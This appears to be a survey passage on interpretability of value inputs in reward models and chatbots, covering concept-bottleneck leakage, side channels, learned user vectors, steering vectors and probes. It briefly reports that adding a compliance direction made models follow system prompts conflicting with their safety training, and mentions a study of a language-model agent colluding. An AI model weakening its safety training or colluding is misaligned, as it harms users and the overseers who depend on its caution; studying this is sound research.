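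They also found four common causes: too little training on the concepts, scores that can hold more information than the concept needs, missing concepts, and a last step too simple for the task. The last cause is a problem for weighted sums, because a linear last step is easy to read but can move complexity back into the scores.

The measures can mislead when used alone. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports the main leakage score for four designs, based on one training run each. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052, and a design that represents each concept by a vector scored 0.098. A design that predicts the answer directly from the image had the lowest score, 0.002. Its concepts contain little extra information because the model can predict the answer without them.

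A shuffling test addresses this more directly. If engineers scramble the concept information so that it no longer matches the concept names, a model that relies on the concepts' meaning should do no better than chance. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (November, 2026) applied this test to a new design that also models how concepts depend on each other. It found no sign of leakage in the new design but strong leakage in "label-free" bottlenecks, which take their concept scores from another model instead of human labels. The label-free model's last step could predict the class from the exact sizes of the scores.

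### Ordinary features beside the values

A side channel passes features other than the named concepts to the last step. Designers add one when the concepts leave out something important, but the decision then no longer has to depend on the concepts.

Suppose a program decides whether to send a reply from its harmlessness score h and from ordinary features of the text. Those features can contain everything that the score was based on, so the network can compute its own estimate t of the same thing. If h and t agree throughout training, t can act as a proxy for h, and the program might end up using

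0.1h + 0.9t

If both are 0.8, the total is 0.8. Changing h to 0.2 lowers the total only to 0.74, because t hasn't changed. The decision depends on little besides harmlessness, but a tester would conclude that harmlessness hardly matters. Koh and colleagues left side channels out of their design because these make it impossible to change one concept in isolation.

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure how much a model relies on its side channel. They run the model normally, then again with the side channel replaced by something that doesn't depend on the input. Their score is the share of predictions that stay the same. Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the side channel, sometimes even when the concepts contained everything the models needed.

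They then added a training penalty for differences between the two predictions. In a test on celebrity photos, a linear model predicted whether a face was young with 84.94% accuracy without the penalty and 84.75% with it. Many of the largest weights belonged to unnamed numbers without the penalty, and to features such as grey hair with it. The trade-off was much worse on a task where the model had to add two handwritten digits. Models with a linear last step were either accurate but dependent on the side channel, or independent of it but very inaccurate.

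ArmoRM's gate is a side channel by this definition, because it carries information about the prompt into the total without going through the named scores. But it can only change how much each score counts, so if two replies to a prompt have identical scores, the gate can't favour either. In a conditioned model f(x, v), anything in x can affect the decision without passing through a score for any value. Adding a value vector to the input therefore doesn't make the model a bottleneck.

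### Why the numbers in a learned user vector need not mean anything

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes its version of the reward model from *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, which learns a vector z for each user. A language model turns several of the user's past comparisons into embeddings, and an encoder uses these to compute the mean and spread of a probability distribution for z. The reward model draws z at random from this distribution during training and uses the mean during testing. A policy can take the same vector as input, as Kim and Kim propose.

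The individual numbers in z can change completely without changing the model's behaviour. When the vector enters a layer, the layer multiplies it by a matrix W. Let R be a rotation, which means that RᵀR = I, the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. If we replace every user's z with Rz and replace W with WRᵀ, the layer computes

(WRᵀ)(Rz) = W(RᵀR)z = Wz

so every later layer receives the same numbers as before, and every output is the same for every user.

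For example, if z is (1, 2) and the layer's coefficients are (3, 1), the result is 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. A quarter turn changes z to (−2, 1) and the coefficients to (−1, 3), and the result is still 2 + 3 = 5. If the first number happened to measure a taste for short replies and the second a taste for formal ones, a 45-degree turn would make each number a mix of the two, and no test of the model's predictions could show which version was right.

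*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* lets a network process z freely. *LoRe* (2025) uses a simpler formula that looks more readable. It learns a few basic reward functions that all users share, and gives each user a weight for each function. A new user needs only a few interactions, because the program has to learn only the weights. For two functions R₁ and R₂, a user's reward is w₁R₁ + w₂R₂. This resembles ArmoRM's sum, but the functions have no names, and the same rewards can be written as

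w₁(R₁ + R₂) + (w₂ − w₁)R₂

A user with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 now has weights of 0.6 and −0.2. The second weight has changed sign, although the user's preferences and the model's predictions are exactly the same.

Restrictions on the weights can rule out many of these changes. For example, requiring non-negative weights rules out the second version. But even when a restriction determines the numbers, it doesn't establish what each one represents. Preference weights such as (0.8, 0.2) avoid this problem because training ties each position to a particular reward, so rotating them would change what the model was trained to do.

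A learned vector is still partly readable. Rotating the vectors preserves the distances and angles between users, so two users with nearby vectors should get similar predictions under every rotated version. A company could therefore tell someone "the model treats you much like these other users", but it couldn't explain what any single number in their vector means.

### Profiles in plain language

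Unlike a vector, a written profile can't be rotated, because its words have meanings outside the model. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025), Sorensen and colleagues have one language model write a short description of a person's values from some of the person's past ratings. A second model, the decoder, uses the description instead of the ratings to predict how the person would rate new cases. The person can read the description, dispute it and change a sentence.

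Giving the decoder readable descriptions instead of the original ratings lost some of the information that helped it predict new ratings, but the descriptions kept over 70% of it.

Sorensen and colleagues wrote prompts for the first model instead of training it further, partly to keep the profiles understandable. Training the two models together could create the same problem as joint training in a concept bottleneck. The first model might learn to use "careful" for one group of people and "cautious" for another, and the decoder might learn the difference, while a person would read the two words as synonyms. Even without such a code, the profile makes only the input readable. It doesn't show how the decoder, which is still a language model, got from "values honesty over comfort" to a particular rating.

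### When is an opaque model acceptable?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is useful because lists of concepts are usually incomplete. A model without a concept for scales, for example, will struggle to recognise reptiles if it can use only the listed concepts. The paper also argues that claims that leakage makes models "uninterpretable" are often too vague to test. It proposes training models to give the right answer when people have corrected all the concepts, so that the models can use the extra information and still respond to corrections.

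A model that responds well to corrections is using its concepts, but it may also rely on other information. Debot and Marra point out that a side channel in such a model can still carry a lot of information about the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions if concepts are missing. This seems to confuse explaining a prediction with making a correct one, because the concept scores in a strict bottleneck account for its prediction even when a missing concept makes that prediction wrong.

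Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts, so training may encode clues about spread in the aggressiveness score. A doctor who corrects that score also erases the clues, and the recommendation may change for a reason unrelated to the tumour's aggressiveness. The researchers conclude that models which represent each concept by a vector may be unsuitable for high-risk uses.

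This is a strong argument against a leaky model that looks readable, but a weaker one against an openly opaque model. Doctors who know they can't read a model's reasons won't try to correct its scores, and they can still compare its recommendations with what happens to patients. An opaque model is reasonable where people can check results this way and nobody has to correct or contest the reasons for a single decision. A side channel is in between, because engineers can at least measure how often it changes the answer.

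Where people do need the reasons, engineers should first measure how much accuracy a readable design loses, since the loss ranged from nothing on the x-rays to 6.5 percentage points on the birds. A large loss often means that a concept is missing. In the cancer example, the engineers could give the model a body scan and add "the cancer has spread" as a concept, so the doctor could see that information and correct it separately.

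## What do a model's internal activations show about values given as input?

Researchers look at activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output, to study the steps that a counterfactual test doesn't show. In a transformer, they mostly use the residual stream, a list of numbers at each token position that every layer takes as input and adds to. In Qwen2.5-7B, the list has 3,584 entries.

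The search usually starts with a comparison. Researchers collect replies that express a value such as security and replies that don't, average the activations of each group at one layer, and subtract:

v = average with the value − average without it

If the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 2), v would be (2, −1). To steer the model, researchers add a multiple of v to the activation h while the model generates text, which gives h + αv. With α = 0.5, an activation of (2, 2) becomes (3, 1.5). To remove the value, they subtract the part of h that lies along v, which turns (2, 2) into (1.2, 2.4). Averaging can hide variation between examples. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering works less well when the activation differences for individual pairs of examples point in different directions.

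Researchers can also get a direction from a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations whether the value is present. A probe shows only that the activations contain this information, and *Representation Without Control* (2026) points out that such information can have no effect on the model's choices. Adding the direction to the activations is a stronger test. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats a consistent change in behaviour after this step as evidence that the representation influences that behaviour.

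### Separating a value from its context

The two groups of texts may differ in more than the value. In *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for texts that did and didn't express security. Words such as "online" and "digital" were common only in the texts that did, and the two groups' lists of the 25 most frequent words had only three words in common. A direction extracted from these texts might represent computers as much as security.

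ConVA uses GPT-4o to write a text that expresses a value and then rewrite it to express the opposite, changing as little else as possible. In the first text of one pair, a school principal introduces an anti-bullying programme. In the second, the same principal decides against it so that students learn to handle conflicts themselves. Limiting the changes reduced the number of words that appear in only one of the two texts from 22 to 8. About 100 pairs per value were enough.

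ConVA then trains a probe, P(h) = σ(w · h + b), and uses w, scaled to length 1, as the value direction. For each activation it adds the smallest multiple ε that raises the probe's output to a chosen level P₀:

ε = (σ⁻¹(P₀) − w · h − b) / length of w

If w · h + b is −1, the probe gives a 27% probability that the value is present. If P₀ is 90%, the sum must rise to about 2.2, which requires an ε of 1.6 when w has length 2. Steering does not change an activation if the probe already gives it a probability above 90%. A separate classifier, the gate, turns steering on only if the user's question involves the value.

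Jin and colleagues tested ConVA mainly on Llama-2-7B. Three people judged whether the replies prioritised the intended value and whether they were fluent.

| Method | Prioritised the value | Fluent |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the value in the prompt | 30–43% | 99–100% |
| Adding a fixed average difference | 47–52% | 85–86% |
| ConVA | 79–87% | 99–100% |

ConVA needed its gate to preserve most of the model's accuracy on four subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. The original model scored 47.6%, ConVA with the gate scored 45.5%, and ConVA without it scored 27.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. *Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026) uses a similar method for Chinese social values, but its gate depends on how closely the model's own activations align with the value direction.

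Controlling the context doesn't remove every confusion. Jin and colleagues found that the security direction makes "security" and "diligence" more likely, but also "Installing", so some of the computing sense of "security" may remain. The directions for security and self-direction had a cosine similarity of 0.51, although Schwartz's theory puts the two values in opposing groups. This is possibly because all the positive texts support a value and all the negative ones resist it, so every direction may contain a general component for support.

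ConVA also handles only one value at a time. In preliminary experiments, Jin and colleagues found it hard to make replies follow specific weights on several values.

### Values in the prompt and values from training

A model can express a value such as security because the prompt asks for it or because its training made it cautious. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, tested whether the two work the same way inside the network. They had models reply to 26,334 opening messages from real chatbot conversations, both without a system prompt and with one that defined one of Schwartz's ten values and told the model to prioritise it. They used 500 wordings of the system prompt per value. GPT-4o-mini then sorted the replies in each condition by whether they expressed the value. The difference between the two groups' average activations gave an "intrinsic" direction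 for the unprompted replies and a "prompted" direction for the others.

The two directions for a value overlapped, so Han and colleagues also tested each one with the overlap removed. They added each version to the activations of Qwen2.5-7B at a middle layer, using the largest multiple that lowered the model's MMLU score by less than five points. The table shows the average increase in the target value on the Portrait Values Questionnaire in five languages, first with fixed answer options and then with free-form answers that GPT-4o scored.

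| Direction added | Fixed options (1 to 6) | Free-form answers (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Intrinsic without the overlap | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted without the overlap | +1.62 | +0.52 |

Both directions worked, even in languages other than the English used to extract them. Han and colleagues conclude that the prompted direction steers better because it contains additional information. The fixed-option results clearly support this. Without the overlap between the two directions, the prompted direction kept 73% of its effect and the intrinsic one kept 27%. In free-form answers, each kept about half. Song and colleagues found that questionnaire scores are a poor guide to ordinary replies, so the smaller difference in free-form answers is probably closer to what users would notice.

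The part shared by the intrinsic and prompted directions seems to carry the meaning of the values. When Han and colleagues plotted the shared parts for all ten values, they formed groups much like those in Schwartz's circle, but the differences between the two directions did not. Amplifying neurons that contribute to the shared part often increased value expression more than amplifying neurons specific to one condition. *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* (2025) also reports that editing a small set of neurons changes value scores. Fewer than 0.4% of neurons were related to values, and most of these were in the middle layers.

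The intrinsic direction produced slightly more varied replies to dilemmas than the prompted one. The number of different two-word sequences divided by the total number was 0.36 with the intrinsic direction and 0.34 with the prompted one. When the part shared by the two directions was removed, the ratios were 0.40 and 0.20. Replies steered towards achievement often used words such as "work" and "project" with the intrinsic direction, and favoured "achievement" and "goals" with the prompted one. Unsteered replies were also less varied when the prompt named a value. A user who asks for a value by name may therefore get replies that keep mentioning it.

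For each value, Han and colleagues also subtracted the intrinsic direction from the prompted one. The ten differences were fairly similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.48, which suggests that prompting adds something unrelated to any particular value, which they identify as compliance with instructions. Adding the average difference made models better at following instructions about grammatical gender in translations, but not at tasks they could barely do, such as producing strictly formatted data. The extraction method may partly explain this, because every prompted reply came with an instruction to express the value, so any reply that expressed the value also followed the instruction.

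*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) found that models also use different, partly overlapping parts to process instructions and worked examples of the same task. Two inputs can therefore express the same request and still have different effects inside a model.

### When the value input conflicts with training

If value prompts work partly through general compliance, a chatbot's response to a helpfulness weight of 0.9 depends on how strongly it follows instructions as well as on how it represents helpfulness. Two chatbots with the same understanding of helpfulness could then respond very differently to the same weight. Han and colleagues also found that adding the compliance direction made models more likely to follow system prompts that conflicted with their safety training. Such a value input could therefore weaken other trained tendencies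 too, such as caution, although the researchers tested prompts naming a single value and not numerical weights.

Changing the activations can also override the prompt. Jin and colleagues told Llama-2 to play someone who violates a value, then applied ConVA for that value. ConVA succeeded about as often as it did without the opposing prompt. If a company steers its model this way, the value weights a user gives may have little effect, and someone reading a log of those weights couldn't tell why.

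Some studies look for the point at which a model resolves a conflict between instructions. *Who is In Charge?* (2025) trained probes to predict which of two conflicting instructions a model would follow, and their performance rose sharply up to about layer 10. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), the best probe had a balanced accuracy of 97%, but a classifier given only the kinds of instructions in conflict, and no activations, reached 80%. Much of a probe's success may therefore reflect which instructions are present rather than the model's decision between them.

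Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, measured instead how each part of a network affects a preference. They gave Llama-3-8B questions with a passage that contradicted what the model had learned, and the preferred answer was the one in the passage. The score was the model's margin in favour of that answer. They then set the output of one attention layer to zero and measured the margin again:

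effect of a layer = margin with the layer − margin without it

If the margin is normally 2 and falls to 0.5 without one layer, that layer's effect is +1.5. If it rises to 3 without another, that layer's effect is −1, so it works against the preferred answer.

For 283 of 300 questions, at least one layer raised the margin by more than 0.5 and another lowered it by more than 0.5. DPO training changed these effects a lot and reversed the average effect of 8 of the 32 layers. But 11 layers still worked against the preferred answer on average, even though the trained model gave that answer far more often. Better behaviour therefore doesn't show that training has removed the opposing tendency.

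Zhang and colleagues used these maps to choose a few places in the network to add small learned changes, and kept the original parameters frozen. The table shows how often the output contained the passage's answer and how often it was only that answer.

| Version of Llama-3-8B | Contained the answer | Exact answer only |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 59.4% | 3.7% |
| After DPO | 88.9% | 44.0% |
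| Small changes while reading the prompt | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| Small changes while reading and writing | 81.9% | 0.0% |

The last two rows show that an intervention can look successful by one measure and fail completely by another. In a separate comparison on the same model, places chosen from the map worked better than random ones (79% against 62–66%), but an older selection method did best (86%), although the map did best on Qwen2.5-14B.

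These preferences concern tasks, such as trusting a passage, rather than named values. Zeroing a layer's output also creates activations that may never occur in normal use. A similar map for harmlessness might still show whether a low weight removes the model's caution or merely overrides it.

### A direction that works may not be the one the model uses

If adding a direction found in a model's activations changes the output, this is evidence of an internal representation that affects the output, which is more than tests on inputs and outputs show. It is weaker evidence that the model uses this direction when nobody intervenes.

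One reason is that many directions can have the same effect. For small changes, the effect of adding v on the output is roughly αJv, where the matrix J describes how sensitive the output is to each activation. If later layers ignore some direction u, then Ju = 0 and

J(v + u) = Jv + Ju = Jv

If later layers ignore the last number in a three-number steering vector, (2, −1, 0) and (2, −1, 5) steer the model identically. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) use this argument in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* to prove that, within the approximation they use, steering results can't single out one direction.

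Their experiments are less convincing than the proof. Adding random perpendicular vectors hardly changed the effect of steering, but these vectors had length 1, which may have been small compared with the steering vector. Two extraction methods also gave sentiment vectors that pointed in largely opposing directions (cosine similarity −0.54) but had similar effects, perhaps because neither had much effect. *How Language Models Choose Sides* provides better evidence of the same problem in probes. Its three probes all predicted the outcome well, but the average similarity between any two of their directions was 0.30 or less.

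A steering vector can also push the activations far outside their usual range. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) gave models examples of a task with the answers scrambled, then, at one layer, added a vector built from correct examples. The Qwen model's task was to put verbs into the past tense, and the Llama model's was to translate English into Spanish. As a reference, they copied the activations from a correct prompt into that layer and every later one. The steering vectors had 54% and 82% of the reference effect, but they were 77 and 26 times as long as the natural difference between activations on correct and scrambled prompts. At the natural length, their effect was under 2%. Copying the correct activation at only one layer also did almost nothing, so the model must normally use more than that activation to produce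 the answer. Shih and colleagues tested only one task and layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there, and neither task involved values.

Prompts also change activations differently from most steering vectors. Steering usually adds the same vector at every token, but Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found that prompts change activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, compared activations for the same stories or images under different questions, such as what a story is about and what emotion it expresses. Adding one fixed vector to every case explained the largest share of the change. But a fixed shift leaves the distances between cases unchanged, so it can't bring stories with the same emotion closer together. They needed a map that also mixed the dimensions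 to nearly reproduce that grouping. A value input that changes how a model compares cases may likewise do more than add a value direction.

*A Push Down the Mountain* (2026) describes a study of collusion by a language-model agent. The prompt's wording affected the agent's behaviour, but adding the internal direction for that wording at the moment of decision did not change the agent's opening order, while adding another direction did. The paper concludes that the wording works through what accumulates in the conversation, so a search of the activations at the moment of decision can miss the effect of an input given much earlier.

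### Does a named input make the search easier?

A named value input makes it easy to produce the matched examples that ConVA had to construct. Researchers can keep a question and reply fixed, run the model with two different value vectors and subtract the activations, much as Heyman and Vandeputte do for prompts with and without an instruction. Any difference must come from the value input, since nothing else changed. However, the difference includes everything the input affects, and the results from Han and colleagues suggest that this would include general compliance. Comparing the differences for several values could help to separate general compliance from the effects specific to each value.

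Finding a value in a model's activations does not show that the model uses it. If a prompt contains "80% harmless", a probe at those words will probably find the number whether or not later layers use it. Shih and colleagues demonstrated this with a puzzle in which a series of moves changes a state, one bit of which depends on the moves' order. They trained one version of Mistral-7B to write down the state after every move and another to give only the final state. They supplied the correct intermediate states to both versions, so a probe could read the written bit perfectly in each.

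Next, they changed the internal representation of that bit without changing the text, and checked whether the model's next state followed from the new value. It did in 93–94% of cases in the version trained to write down each state, but in only 44–51% in the version trained on final answers, where chance is about 50%. Changing the next move also changed the result correctly, so the edit had replaced the state rather than just pushing the model towards a particular answer.

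This is the closest test of whether naming a quantity helps, and it suggests that naming helps if training also makes later steps depend on that quantity. But the puzzle has exact rules, and the model wrote the named quantity itself rather than receiving it as an input value vector. None of these studies trained matching models with and without a named value input and compared how easily researchers could find the value inside them.

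Researchers could run a similar experiment with preference weights. They could leave a helpfulness weight of 0.8 in the prompt, change the model's internal representation of it to 0.2, and check whether the chatbot switches from reply A to reply B about the wasps' nest. They could then make the same edit for the question about baking bread. There, the reply should change only if the model follows a crude rule instead of weighing the two values.
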